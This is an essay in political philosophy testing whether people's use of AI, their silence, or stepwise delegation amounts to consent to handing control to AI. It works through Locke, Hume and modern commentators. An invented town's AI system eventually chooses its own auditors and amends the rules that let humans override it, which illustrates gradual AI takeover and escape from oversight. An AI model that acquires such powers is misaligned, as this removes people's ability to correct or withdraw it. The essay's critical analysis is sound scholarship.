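# Tacit Consent and Gradual Acquiescence as Grounds for Handing Control to AI

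## The claim that people are already agreeing to a handover to AI

Tacit consent is agreement that a person gives by silence or inaction, where everyone involved understands that silence means yes. For example, a man writes to six friends that he will book a table for eight o'clock unless one of them objects by noon. If nobody replies, all six have agreed to eight o'clock. Political philosophers have applied the idea to government since the seventeenth century, when John Locke used it to explain how people who never swore allegiance to a government could still owe it obedience.

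Some people hold that humanity could rightly hand control of the world to artificial intelligence (AI) systems if it agreed to do so. Humanity has never been asked, and may never be. A defender of the handover may therefore argue that people show their agreement by continuing to use AI, by not objecting to it, or by accepting many small acts of delegation one after another. If any of these counts as consent, people may already be agreeing to a handover.

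### Handover, delegation and the loss of power

A handover gives AI systems lasting final say over a society's main decisions, in a way that people can no longer reverse at will. Delegation means letting another party do a task or make a decision while keeping the power to take it back. Even a very important decision can be delegated. For example, a parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates has only delegated that decision, because it can repeal the bank's statute. Some cases are doubtful, since people may keep the formal power to take a decision back after using that power has become ruinously harmful.

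An AI system can gain power without any person losing it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two senses of power that arguments about AI tend to conflate. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. People lose when they fall under someone else's illegitimate power-over, but everyone's power-to can grow at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the patients who recover can do more too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. Showing that humans will end up with less power requires further premises.

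Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, described three kinds of human loss: domination (subjection to illegitimate power), incapacitation (loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life) and disenfranchisement (loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation). One can occur without the others. In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy in which humans have no say. A handover comes closest to disenfranchisement, but it is also something people cannot reverse at will. It need not involve incapacitation, and a comfortable population could undergo one without much noticing.

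Bales introduces consent with an example from the philosopher Amy Allen. A basketball coach has power over her players because she decides how they train and who plays where, but she has their consent and uses the power to build their skills and careers. It would be odd to say that she disempowers them, though the example does not show whether this is because of the players' consent or the coach's good aims. A player can also leave the team, which makes the coach's authority a case of delegation.

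### What consent does

Consent changes what one person may do to another. A surgeon who opens a patient's abdomen against her will assaults her, even if the operation does her as much good as one she agreed to. If people consented to a handover, it would not wrong them, even if they later regretted it. Without their consent, its benefits might still count in its favour, but whoever brought it about would need some other justification for imposing it.

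The political philosopher A. John Simmons set out the usual conditions for valid consent in *Consent* (1998), an entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The person must know the crucial facts, unless her ignorance is her own fault, and she must be competent, which a drunk or a small child is not. She must act voluntarily, free of coercion and exploitation, and intend her act to give consent. Consent also needs a definite object, which Simmons's conditions on knowledge and content presuppose; for example, a woman who lends her neighbour a car for Saturday has not agreed to sell it.

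Simmons's last condition concerns what a person agrees to. Most legal systems refuse to enforce a contract to become a slave. A handover is similar in that it also gives up the power to withdraw later, so a critic could argue that no consent could authorise it, however free and well informed. Anyone who justifies a handover by consent has to answer this objection. Simmons also denied that ancestors can consent on behalf of their descendants, which matters for a handover that is meant to last.

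Acquiescence is going along with something without resisting it, whether or not one agrees to it. People who live under a flight path and have stopped complaining to the airport acquiesce in the noise, though few of them ever agreed to it. Approval is an attitude, and a person can have it without consenting. She might come home to find that the neighbours have cut down her dying tree, and be glad. She can also consent without approving, as when she signs the form for an operation she dreads.

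A prediction that people will accept something is not consent, and neither is their approval. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment depends, among other claims, on the claim that "humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems". This helps explain how AI systems could become powerful, but it does not by itself make their power rightful.

The same largely applies to the claim that people *would* agree if they were asked, or if they were fully rational. Simmons held that people who appeal to hypothetical consent in this way are really arguing that an arrangement is good or acceptable, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. He made an exception for people who would have consented if they had been able to, such as an unconscious patient whom a doctor treats without asking. That exception does not cover a handover to AI, because people can still be asked.

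### Three arguments

The argument that people are already agreeing to a handover takes three forms. Each combines a claim about how people behave with a moral claim about what that behaviour amounts to.

The argument from use:

1. People use AI systems that they could give up.
2. To use an AI system that one could give up is to consent to the control that it gains through that use.
3. So people consent to the control that AI systems gain through use.

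The argument from silence:

1. People could object to the growing control of AI systems, and they do not.
2. The silence of people who could object is consent.
3. So people consent to the growing control of AI systems.

The argument from steps:

1. People agree to each act of delegation to AI systems.
2. Whoever consents to each step of a process consents to its result (the step principle).
3. The acts of delegation end in a handover.
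4. So people consent to a handover.

In all three arguments the conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject a premise. Only the argument from steps reaches a conclusion about a handover. The arguments from use and from silence conclude that people consent to whatever control AI systems have gained so far. To extend them to a handover, a defender must add that this control will at some point amount to one and that the consent covers it. The argument from steps assumes, in its first premise, that people agree to each delegation. Sometimes they do so expressly, by a vote or a signature. Where they do not, a defender has to treat use or silence as agreement.

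The premise that people have stayed silent is also not true of everyone. Some have objected in public, including those who signed the 2023 petition for a six-month moratorium on certain kinds of AI research. The argument therefore applies at most to people who have kept quiet.

### Who defends succession, and on what grounds

Several writers welcome "succession", their term for a future in which AI systems take over from humans as the leading force in the world. The best known of them make none of the three arguments above, and consent plays only a small part in their own case for succession.

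Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a Turing Award winner, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". His four reasons were that humanity has no unified point of view or consensus about how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. None of these reasons depends on people's consent, and if they are right, refusal would not prevent succession. The first also makes consent harder to find, since a humanity without a common view would struggle to agree to a handover.

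Later in the same conversation, Sutton raised something like consent. He said that change, if it comes, should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. He did not say whose agreement would be needed or how it would be expressed. The remark is therefore a condition on a good succession, and he did not claim that anyone has met it. He also told Patel that most people have little influence on who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. The title of his interview with Daniel Faggella, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, is a stronger version of the same idea. This makes a handover look like a smaller loss, and it also gives consent a smaller role, because people cannot pass on a say they never had.

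Sutton's public talks lean further towards acceptance. In *The future of AI* (2026) he argued for "decentralized cooperation" and against centralised control based on fear. According to an earlier report by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI. Not resisting is a form of acquiescence, which people can give without agreeing to anything.

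Patel's own reply came close to the condition that consent must have a definite object. He said that someone in Russia in the 1900s might well have thought the country needed change, but the Bolshevik Revolution was change too. Patel would want to know which kind of change was on offer before "signing on the dotted line".

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in his *Quillette* essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that future AIs will literally be humanity's descendants because they will carry on human culture, including law, friendship and democracy. He considers it an evolutionary mistake to favour one's own generation over them. The essay does not appeal to consent, and children do not usually need their parents' consent to inherit the world.

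On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson was more concerned with how people could live safely beside much abler machines. *Prefer Law To Values* compares the later stages to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect her property, and Hanson argued that humans among robots should likewise care less about the robots' values than about a "mutually acceptable law". *Seek Peace, Not Values* proposes that robots keep the peace among themselves through the same institutions that keep it between them and humans, so that the robots have their own reasons to preserve those institutions. In this account, both sides consent to each trade, but nobody agrees to robots having the final say. This matters because whoever has the final say can change the law on which the humans' safety depends.

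In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson also suggested that such a world could arrive without any break, with machines slowly taking over the social roles humans had held while cities, firms and professions changed little. People would then have to live on assets instead of wages, and those without assets, insurance or charity could starve.

The closest thing to a consent-based defence of a handover comes from an online forum, where one participant objected to AIs seizing power by unlawful or violent means but had "far fewer objections" to their gaining it gradually, through legal rights and voluntary trade with humans. Another user, loic, quoted this and asked about a case in which AIs legally buy up farmland for other purposes until large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. Every seller in that case consented to a sale, but the people who go hungry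 may have sold nothing, and it is hard to see what they agreed to.

Academic work that applies theories of consent to AI has mostly examined delegation rather than succession. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, assessed the use of AI in public governance, in areas such as welfare and policing, against five social contract theories and against explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. They found a legitimacy gap under all five theories. They treated AI systems as means through which political power passes, not as agents in their own right, so their findings concern delegation. If they are right, consent is already in doubt at a stage when people could still take back all the power they have delegated.

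### A town that delegates in six steps

The three arguments are easier to test on an invented town. It has an elected council, a clerk's office and an AI system that the council bought to save money. Over several years, the town gives the system more to do.

1. The system drafts the town's letters, which officials read and sign.
2. It ranks applications for building permits, and a clerk decides each one.
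3. It decides the permits itself, and its decision stands unless a clerk objects.
4. It proposes the yearly budget, which the council debates and votes on.
5. Its budget takes effect unless the council votes it down.
6. It chooses its own auditors and amends its own rules.

The council approves each change at an open meeting, based on reports that the previous one worked well, but it never votes on the six together. Residents hear about the changes from a notice on the town's website, and few come to the meetings. Most apply for permits through the system because it is quick, although the office still accepts paper forms. The case therefore gives some support to all three arguments, because residents use a system they could avoid, they and the clerks could object but seldom do, and their representatives have approved the changes six times.

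Through the fifth step, the town has only delegated. The system has a great deal of influence by then, and an inattentive council may let its budgets through for years, but the council can still reject a budget or cancel the whole arrangement by an ordinary vote. The sixth step is different in kind because it lets the system amend rules, including the one that lets a clerk object and the one that lets the council vote a budget down. If the system leaves both in place, the council's votes still count, but they count because the system has not changed the rule.

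## Locke on tacit consent and its limits

The residents of the invented town never voted on its AI system, and most of them only live there and apply for permits. The English philosopher John Locke thought even less could oblige a person to obey. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), he argued that a traveller who uses a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. Defenders of the handover could cite this argument, but Locke also put narrow limits on what such consent can achieve.

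### Why Locke needed tacit consent

Locke wrote against Sir Robert Filmer, who traced the power of kings back to Adam's authority as a father. Locke held that people are by nature free and equal, and that only a person's own consent can put him under anyone's political power. This raised a difficulty, since few people have ever sworn to join a state. The founders' agreement could not bind their descendants, because Locke thought that every child grows up free to choose which society to join. He answered that people do consent, but "separately in their turns", as each comes of age. Because they don't do it together, nobody notices, and people conclude that they are born subjects.

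Locke held that once people have each agreed to form a community, its majority decides for all of them. He thought that unanimity on every decision was close to impossible, since illness and business keep people away from assemblies and opinions differ. So a Lockean needs each citizen to have agreed to belong to the community whose majority decides, but not to each use of AI by its government.

In section 119, Locke asks what counts as tacit consent and how far it binds someone who has said nothing. He answers that anyone who possesses or enjoys any part of a government's territory consents to obey its laws, whether he owns land there for ever, takes a lodging for a week or travels on the highway. The consent reaches "as far as the very being of any one within the territories". This standard is much broader than the one in the case of the six friends and the dinner booking, where everyone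 knew what silence meant. Locke counts the enjoyment itself as consent, without asking whether the traveller knows that he is consenting, which puts his view closer to the argument from use than to the argument from silence.

Locke's reason, in section 120, is that people who form a commonwealth put their land under it as well, since it would be contradictory to join a society to protect property and then exempt their own from its laws. Whoever later inherits or buys the land takes it with that condition attached. This makes sense for a man who buys a field inside a kingdom, but less sense for a traveller, who takes over no land and may not know whose road he is on.

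In section 121, Locke limits the obligation that tacit consent creates. The government has direct jurisdiction only over the land and reaches the owner through it, so his obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land. If he sells it or gives it away, he may join another commonwealth, or found a new one with others in some empty part of the world. By contrast, a person who has consented expressly remains a subject for life, unless the government collapses or a public act expels him.

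Tacit consent also does not make anyone a member of a commonwealth. Locke compares a person who lives quietly under a country's laws to a guest in another man's household, who follows its rules during his stay without joining the family. Foreigners can live their whole lives under a government, enjoying its protection and owing it obedience, without becoming members. Only "positive engagement, and express promise and compact" makes someone a member.

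Suppose that using an AI system is like travelling on the highway in Locke's account of tacit consent. A resident who applies for a permit through the town's system has to follow the system's rules while she uses it. That obligation ends when she goes back to paper forms, whether she used the system for a week or ten years. Her use may not add any obligation, because living in the town already obliges her to obey the council's permit rules. Using the system this way does not resemble consent to a handover, which is meant to last.

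Locke attached the obligation to something a person could give up, and he assumed that there was somewhere else to go. This counts against the possible reply that the obligation will never lapse because people will never stop enjoying what AI provides. David Hume used the example of a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep to attack the assumption that people can go elsewhere. If AI systems had the final say everywhere, that assumption would fail for everyone.

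### How fathers became kings

Locke's account of early government resembles the argument from steps. His opponents pointed out that the oldest recorded governments were mostly monarchies that seemed to have grown out of families. Locke accepted much of this history but denied that it showed a father's natural right to rule.

As Locke tells it, a father rightly rules his children, but only until they grow up. In a thinly populated country, someone still had to settle quarrels, and the grown children kept taking theirs to their father, who had always settled them. For him to keep ruling, they only had to leave the power to punish wrongs to him alone. Locke thought every free person has this power by nature. The father's government seemed "without any change barely to continue". Locke calls the children's consent "tacit, and scarce avoidable", and writes that fathers became monarchs "by an insensible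 change".

The next stage took generations. Each eldest son succeeded his father, the rule was mild and fell equally on everyone, and so, in section 110, "every one acquiesced, till time seemed to have confirmed it". The family now appeared to have a right of succession by prescription, a title that comes from long, undisturbed possession. Nobody had thought of limiting the ruler's power because, Locke explains, these people had never lived under a tyrant, owned little that anyone would covet, and feared outsiders more than one another.

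Later rulers kept the power "without doing the business for which it was given", and flatterers taught them to have interests separate from their people's. According to section 111, people only then examined where government came from and looked for ways to restrain it. Earlier, Locke says people could not feel safe until they had placed lawmaking in a collective body, such as a senate or parliament.

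He found the same pattern in settled monarchies. Prerogative, the ruler's power to act for the public good without the law's direction and sometimes against it, was always largest under England's best kings, because people saw what those kings used it for and did not object. Their successors then claimed the same power as a right of the office, to use as they pleased. Locke uses this to explain an old saying that a people's freedom is never in more danger than under a good king. The town's council runs the same risk when it approves each change because the previous one worked well, since a good record with building permits is weak evidence about the budget. When a supplier replaces an AI system with a new version, the new version also takes over the powers granted because of the old version's record.

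Locke thought that the father-kings' subjects had consented to their rule and that most early rulers had governed well, so he did not consider these kings usurpers. He therefore allowed that a rightful government could grow out of habit and small permissions, without a meeting or a vote. This concession supports the argument from steps, and a defender of the handover can fairly use it.

But the fathers held this power in trust, to be used for the public good. When people later limited it by law, they took away nothing that belonged to the ruler. Locke says they only declared that they had never meant to give him power for any other purpose. So their acquiescence never covered all the power that rulers had come to hold. Locke's history counts against the step principle, because the people accepted every reign without accepting a king's right to harm them.

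Two further features of Locke's story make it hard to apply to AI. He set it in places where families could move to unoccupied land, so the children who stayed could have left. And people who regretted their ancestors' trust could still build parliaments and limit their kings. Handing control to AI would remove that second safeguard. The history is also largely conjecture, and Locke claimed only that it was probable.

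Locke also gives reasons to doubt that silence shows consent. Critics feared that his theory would invite constant rebellion, and he answered that people are "hardly to be prevailed with to amend the acknowledged faults" in a government they are used to. If so, their failure to object is poor evidence that they agree. He thought people would rouse themselves once a long train of abuses, all tending the same way, made the rulers' design visible. A gradual handover to AI may involve no abuses or design, only a series of sensible purchases, so nothing would rouse them. Locke insisted that people may act to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, because telling them to look after their liberty once their chains were on would be "rather mockery than relief".

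### What consent cannot do

Some of Locke's limits hold however clearly people consent, including one that protects later generations. In section 116, he says that a man must keep his own promises but "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". The man's grown son is as free as he is, and nobody can give away someone else's liberty. So if everyone alive voted to hand control to AI permanently, they would be consenting only for themselves.

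A defender of handing control to AI could draw on Locke's view that a father can attach conditions to the land he leaves, so that a son who wants the estate must accept the government that comes with it. The argument would be that the next generation will inherit an economy run by AI and accept its terms by living on it. But Locke's heir can turn down the estate and live elsewhere, while people who turned down the whole world's economy would have no way to feed themselves.

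Locke also denied that people can consent to arbitrary power. In section 23, he argues that a man cannot by agreement "enslave himself to any one" or give another person absolute, arbitrary power over him, including the power to kill him at will. Nobody can give more power than he has, and Locke thought that nobody has the power to end his own life at will, because people are the property of the God who made them. In section 135, he applies the argument to government. A legislature has only the power that the members of society gave up to it, and none of them had arbitrary power over anyone's life or property.

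A reader who thinks people own their lives can reject the premise about God, and the argument then needs other support. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, held that a deliberate act of consent can sometimes bind a person even to an unjust institution.

The prohibition is also narrower than it may seem. Locke says that absolute power is not arbitrary merely because it is absolute. A sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but cannot order him to hand over a penny, because the sergeant's power exists only to preserve the army. Power is arbitrary when the ruler governs by sudden decrees and his own will, without settled and published laws. An AI system that ruled by published laws, for the public good, and taxed people only with their consent would not obviously be arbitrary.

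Such a system could still fail another of Locke's tests. Locke thought that when one ruler holds all the power and subjects have no independent judge to appeal to, they and the ruler are still in a state of nature. At the sixth step, the town's system chooses its own auditors and can abolish the clerk's right to object. A resident who thought the system had broken its rules might then have nobody else to complain to. Locke also says that people keep the right to judge for themselves whether they have cause to resist their rulers, and that "this judgment they cannot part with".

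The limit most relevant to the town is in section 141, where Locke says that the legislature "cannot transfer the power of making laws to any other hands". The people delegated that power to it "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". The ban does not apply to the people themselves, since Locke says that they alone can decide the form of their government and who will make its laws. They have no duty to obey laws made by anyone else who takes over lawmaking without their authority.

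The first four steps in the town pass this test, because officials or the council still make every rule. The fifth is arguable. A strict reader could object that a budget now takes effect without a council vote, but the council wrote the rule that gives its silence that effect and can repeal it at its next meeting. The sixth step clearly fails, because the system can now amend the town's rules for making rules. By approving this step, the council has tried to make a legislator, which it never had the power to do, even if it approved all six steps. For a Lockean, then, the argument from steps fails at the point where delegation becomes a handover, unless the residents themselves agree to the handover.

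### Officials who rely on AI

Public disputes over AI in government have so far concerned smaller transfers. In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Section 141 does not forbid what Kristersson described, because a prime minister who asks for a second opinion gives nobody the power to make laws and can ignore the answer.

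Albania went further, at least in name, in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as the minister in charge of public procurement. He said it would keep corruption out of public tenders, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so this was delegation, with a human being still holding the power and able to withdraw it. Awarding contracts is also executive work, which section 141 does not cover. A Lockean would instead worry about whether a company that lost a tender on Diella's decision could go to a court with the power to overturn it, because Locke required governments to decide people's rights by published laws and "known authorized judges".

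In October 2025, Rama announced a plan that comes closer to lawmaking. He wanted 83 more assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, to keep a record of debates and suggest responses. Members who took such suggestions would keep their votes, so the plan would not violate section 141, but it might conflict with a passage in section 222. Locke says there that people choose representatives to act and advise after examination and mature debate, which representatives cannot do if they settle their votes before they hear the debate. He was attacking kings who made candidates promise their votes in advance. The point would also apply to a member who missed the debate and voted as the assistant proposed, but not to one who used the assistant to check a figure.

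### Does consent do any work in Locke's theory?

If standing on the highway counts as consent, nobody inside a country can fail to consent. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin concluded that personal consent is not what obliges people in Locke's theory. As Simmons reports her argument, Locke's test would make residence under the worst tyranny a form of consent, but Locke denied that anyone could owe obedience to a tyrant. Pitkin proposed that people tacitly consent only to the terms on which the founders set up the government. She also thought that Locke treated those terms as self-evident, so it hardly matters whether any founders agreed to them. On her reading, people owe obedience because the government keeps within the right limits.

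Simmons replied that consent could be necessary without being sufficient. He imagined promising a friend to help him commit a murder, and also promising him half a year's income. Both are real promises, but only the second creates an obligation. He owes the money because he promised it, not because giving it is morally acceptable. The wrongness of murder only keeps the other promise from binding him. In the same way, people under a tyrant may consent and owe him nothing, while people under a good government owe it obedience because they consented. Simmons cited section 23 in support. He admitted that section 119 reads as if consent were always enough, and suggested that Locke was thinking of good governments there or had been careless.

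This is the better reading of Locke because it fits his remark, in the chapter on conquest, that no government has a right to obedience from people who have not freely consented to it. He could hardly have written that if only a government's quality mattered. But this reading does not justify his claim that merely travelling on a highway gives tacit consent. Simmons called it a "patent absurdity" that someone could give binding consent without intending to, and he thought Locke had confused consent with acts that merely imply it.

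Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defended Locke by applying ordinary legal reasoning to the text. He read tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which contrary evidence can rebut. A court might similarly presume that a letter with the right address and postage arrived until the addressee shows that it did not. On this reading, using a road is not itself an act of consent, but others may reasonably presume that the traveller has consented until something shows otherwise. Davis held that people give express consent chiefly by seeking to vote. He conceded that the theory, read this way, fails all four of the usual criteria for a theory of the obligation to obey the law. He concluded that the criteria should be weakened, though someone more committed to them could reject the theory instead.

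These readings bear on the claim that people are already consenting to a handover. If Pitkin is right, a Lockean should ask whether AI systems would govern well, and people's use of them or silence about them is not evidence either way. On Simmons's view, a defender of the claim has to find acts that people meant as consent, and a resident who applies for a building permit means only to build something. Davis's reading helps the defender most, because it would count silent users as consenting until there was evidence against it. Some people have already objected in public, which is some evidence against it. Presuming that a resident accepts a new lawmaker she has hardly heard of is also different from presuming that she accepts the laws of a familiar government.

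### What a strict Lockean could grant

A strict Lockean could accept that authority sometimes becomes rightful without anyone noticing when it did. She could also accept that people living under a government that uses AI are obliged to obey its lawful decisions while they stay, even if nobody asked them about the AI. These two claims are enough to justify a good deal of delegation, including the first four steps in the town and perhaps the fifth.

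A follower of Locke might even accept an AI as ruler. Locke allowed a people to set up whatever form of government they thought fit, and he did not blame the early societies that put one man in charge without express limits. He never considered a ruler that was not human. Still, if a people chose an AI by an open majority vote, to govern by published laws and for the public good, the main objections in sections 23, 135 and 141 of the Second Treatise would not apply.

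Such a ruler could be hard to remove. Locke calls the legislative power "sacred and unalterable in the hands where the community have once placed it", and the people may take it back when their rulers betray the trust, but not simply because they change their minds. So a Lockean could accept a grant of final say that people cannot withdraw at will, which comes close to a handover. She would still insist that the people be able to judge whether the system has betrayed its trust and to remove it if it has, and that their children be free to refuse it when they grow up. A defender who accepted these conditions would have to give up the claim that using the system or staying silent had already settled the matter, and propose a system that people could still remove.

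## Hume's objections, and his view that long acquiescence can give authority

The Scottish philosopher David Hume agreed with Locke that tyranny frees people from the duty to obey, but he rejected Locke's explanation of that duty. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he argued that hardly anyone has consented to the government they live under, expressly or tacitly, and that most people owe it obedience anyway. The first claim counts against the idea that people are already consenting to a handover of control to AI. The second could help a defender of the handover, because Hume thought power could become rightful if people put up with it for long enough.

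Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but he argued that it had hardly ever existed, since almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even in England's Revolution of 1688, a majority of some seven hundred people decided the succession for nearly ten million. Hume did not doubt that most of the ten million accepted the result willingly, but the decision had not been left to them, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit.

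### Why living under a government is not consent

Hume argued that a person can consent tacitly only where he "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". People born under an established government think they owe it obedience by birth, so Hume thought it absurd to treat their staying as a choice, which they would deny making. In *Of the source of allegiance*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he explained that even a tacit promise takes an act of will, and nobody can will something without noticing. He added that no rebel had ever defended himself by saying that he took up arms as soon as he came of age, and so had never had time to consent.

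This condition creates a problem for anyone who argues both that succession is inevitable and that people are consenting to it. Someone who believes Richard Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable does not think it depends on their choice. They may still think they can choose whether to use a chatbot, but that is a much smaller matter. As more people come to believe that succession is inevitable, fewer remain whose silence could be consent.

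Hume also denied that a poor peasant or artisan is free to leave his country when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Some rulers had forbidden their subjects to leave. Hume thought a prince might reasonably do this to prevent depopulation, and that his subjects would still owe him allegiance even though he had taken away their choice. If so, their allegiance had never depended on that choice. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), a paper on the power of AI and digital platforms, similarly holds that consent to online services has moral force only if the person has a reasonable alternative.

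Hume also imagined a usurper who drives out the lawful king and keeps such disciplined troops that for ten or twelve years nobody rebels or even murmurs. The people hate him and obey because they must. When the old king returns with a foreign army, they welcome him with joy. Hume pointed out that if living quietly under the king shows tacit consent, the people had given the same consent to the usurper.

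The argument from silence faces a serious objection. Residents who dread the town's AI system but see no way to remove it may stay away from council meetings, as may residents who are delighted with it. To tell the two groups apart, an observer would need to know what else the residents could have done and what they would have had to give up to do it.

### The ship and AI

Hume's best-known example is a man who is carried aboard a ship while asleep and will drown if he leaves. Hume thought it absurd to say that by staying the man freely consents to the authority of the ship's master.

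The sleeping man corresponds to anyone who comes under AI control without choosing to. Children born into a society that already runs on AI are the clearest case. Adults can be in a similar position when an employer, a bank or a town council adopts an AI system without asking them.

In Hume's ship analogy, the master is whoever has the final say. Today that is people in the governments and companies that make, buy and regulate AI systems, and after a handover it would be the AI systems themselves. Hume's ship has the same master throughout, but a handover would replace the master during the voyage. A passenger who accepted the first master, perhaps by agreeing to a company's terms of service, has not accepted the second by doing so.

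The ocean stands for what a person loses by refusing or giving up an arrangement. Hume's passenger would lose his life. A resident of the town who returns to paper forms would lose some time, and an employee who refuses to use her firm's AI system might lose her job. If AI systems ran the supply of food, money and medicine everywhere, a person who stopped using them would lose nearly as much as Hume's passenger.

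Hume's example of the ship does not show that people who use AI today have no choice. His passenger was carried aboard asleep, but many users opened an account because they expected it to be useful. Many could also stop tomorrow and lose little more than convenience, whereas the passenger can leave only by jumping into the sea. Citizens can still act together through parliaments, which can regulate AI systems or switch off those that governments use.

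But these differences don't establish consent to a handover. A person who boards a boat for a tour of the harbour has not agreed to cross the ocean. People who choose to use AI also affect others who haven't chosen it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* gives the example of data sharing, which lets companies draw inferences about people who never agreed to share their own data. Nobody has the authority to accept such consequences on another person's behalf. Giving up AI may also become harder as people come to depend on it. Tacit consent is therefore most plausible now, when there is the least AI control to consent to.

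Hume thought the "truest tacit consent" of this kind came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler, government and laws. Someone who moved to the invented town after the sixth step, knowing what the AI system could do and having other towns to choose from, would be in a similar position, but not if every town had the same system.

### Puryear's defence of consent by residence

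The philosopher Stephen Puryear (2019) replied to Hume in detail in *Consent by Residence*, defending the view that adults tacitly consent to a state's lawful actions by living within its borders. He answered each of the critics' usual objections: that consent must be intentional, informed and voluntary, and that residence is normally none of these.

On intention, Puryear described a sign outside a port terminal in Barbados, which said that entering counted as valid consent to a search. He went in to reach the city, not to consent to a search, but he knew what the sign said and entered freely, so he could not have complained that he had no intention to consent. Puryear also argued that a person who consents by inaction need not even intend the inaction. Suppose a host announces that any guest who stays past ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning. A guest who heard this but lost track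 of the time and is still there at half past ten has to help pay.

Puryear held that a person need not know that she is consenting, as long as others could reasonably expect her to know. Educated adults understand that they submit to another country's laws by entering it. He thought it irrational to believe this while denying that people submit to their own country's laws by choosing to stay.

Puryear's answer on voluntariness is the most important here because it bears directly on Hume's example of the ship. He borrowed a case from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man cannot leave, but he stays willingly because he is glad to be there. Puryear concluded that staying is voluntary when a person wants to stay, whether or not she could leave. He thought that most residents of liberal democracies do want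 to stay. He guessed, without citing a survey, that people who stay only because they cannot leave are probably less than ten percent of the United States population. He accepted that these people do not consent by residence, and he made the same exception for people whose wishes result from manipulation that bypasses their reason.

This reply weakens Hume's objection. A man who woke on the ship, liked it and would gladly have bought a ticket would be staying willingly, even if leaving meant drowning. So AI rule over every country would not by itself prevent people from consenting to it. In this respect, Puryear's theory could still apply under worldwide AI rule. Locke's could not, because he assumed that people who disliked a government could go elsewhere.

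The rest of Puryear's argument carries over less well. He relied on people's experience of crossing borders to show that they should know what residence means. If AI systems ruled everywhere, nobody could enter their territory from outside. There is also nothing like the Barbados sign today. Nobody has established that using AI, or living in a country that uses it, counts as consent to its rule, so people can hardly be at fault for not knowing.

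Puryear also separated wanting to live in a state from accepting its authority, and his theory needs only the first. Under a worldwide AI government, this would mean wanting to keep living on Earth, near one's family and friends. Most people would want that under almost any ruler, so it would be little evidence of whether they accepted this one. If AI systems had taught, informed and advised these people for years, a defender would also have to show that the systems had not manipulated them into being content.

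A defender could apply Puryear's theory to consent given before the handover, arguing that residents who consent to their state's lawful actions have already consented to a lawful transfer of control to AI. But under Puryear's knowledge condition, a person must know what she is consenting to as well as that she is consenting. Residents can expect their state to levy taxes and change traffic laws, even if they do not know the details. It is much less clear that they should expect it to give up its own power to decide. People who stayed after a long public debate about such a plan would be in a different position from people who had never heard of it.

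### How acquiescence becomes authority

Hume thought that governments could have authority without their subjects' consent. Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that three successive sections of the *Treatise* deal with where the duty to obey comes from, how far it extends and to whom people owe it.

Hume thought people have a duty to obey government because society could not survive without government, and government could not work without obedience. The rival view was that people must obey because they promised to. Hume replied that the only good explanation of why people must keep their promises is that society depends on it. That would explain the duty to obey without any promise.

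Hume's account of how government began is close to the argument from steps. Early chieftains probably gained influence in war. In peacetime, they intervened in particular disputes, and because people found this useful, they did so more often. These frequent interventions produced "a voluntary, and therefore precarious, acquiescence", which people could still withdraw.

In *Of the Origin of Government*, Hume wrote that this stage ended once the chieftain had a revenue. He could then reward his supporters and punish the disobedient, and for most people submission "was no longer a matter of choice". People could not have foreseen this when they first brought him their quarrels. In the invented town, the council's acquiescence remains precarious through the fifth step, because the council can still cancel the system. The sixth step removes that choice, as the revenue did for the chieftain's people.

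Society needs people to obey some government, but this does not settle which one. In *Of the objects of allegiance*, Hume argued that people would never stop quarrelling if they chose rulers by asking who would serve the public best. Custom settles the matter instead, because people who have long obeyed the same rulers come to regard their rule as just, even if it began in violence. Hume called this long possession and ranked it first among the sources of a ruler's title, ahead of present possession, conquest, succession and positive law.

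Hume thought that the more power a ruler had gained, the longer he had to hold it before possession gave him authority. A man may quickly feel that a horse or a suit of clothes is his, but a century is hardly enough to settle a new government. A ruler who adds to the power he already has needs less time than one who has usurped all of it. Hume wrote that the kings of France had been absolute for only about two reigns, yet the French already found it extravagant to talk of their liberties. He supported these observations about how people think with historical examples, but not with systematic evidence.

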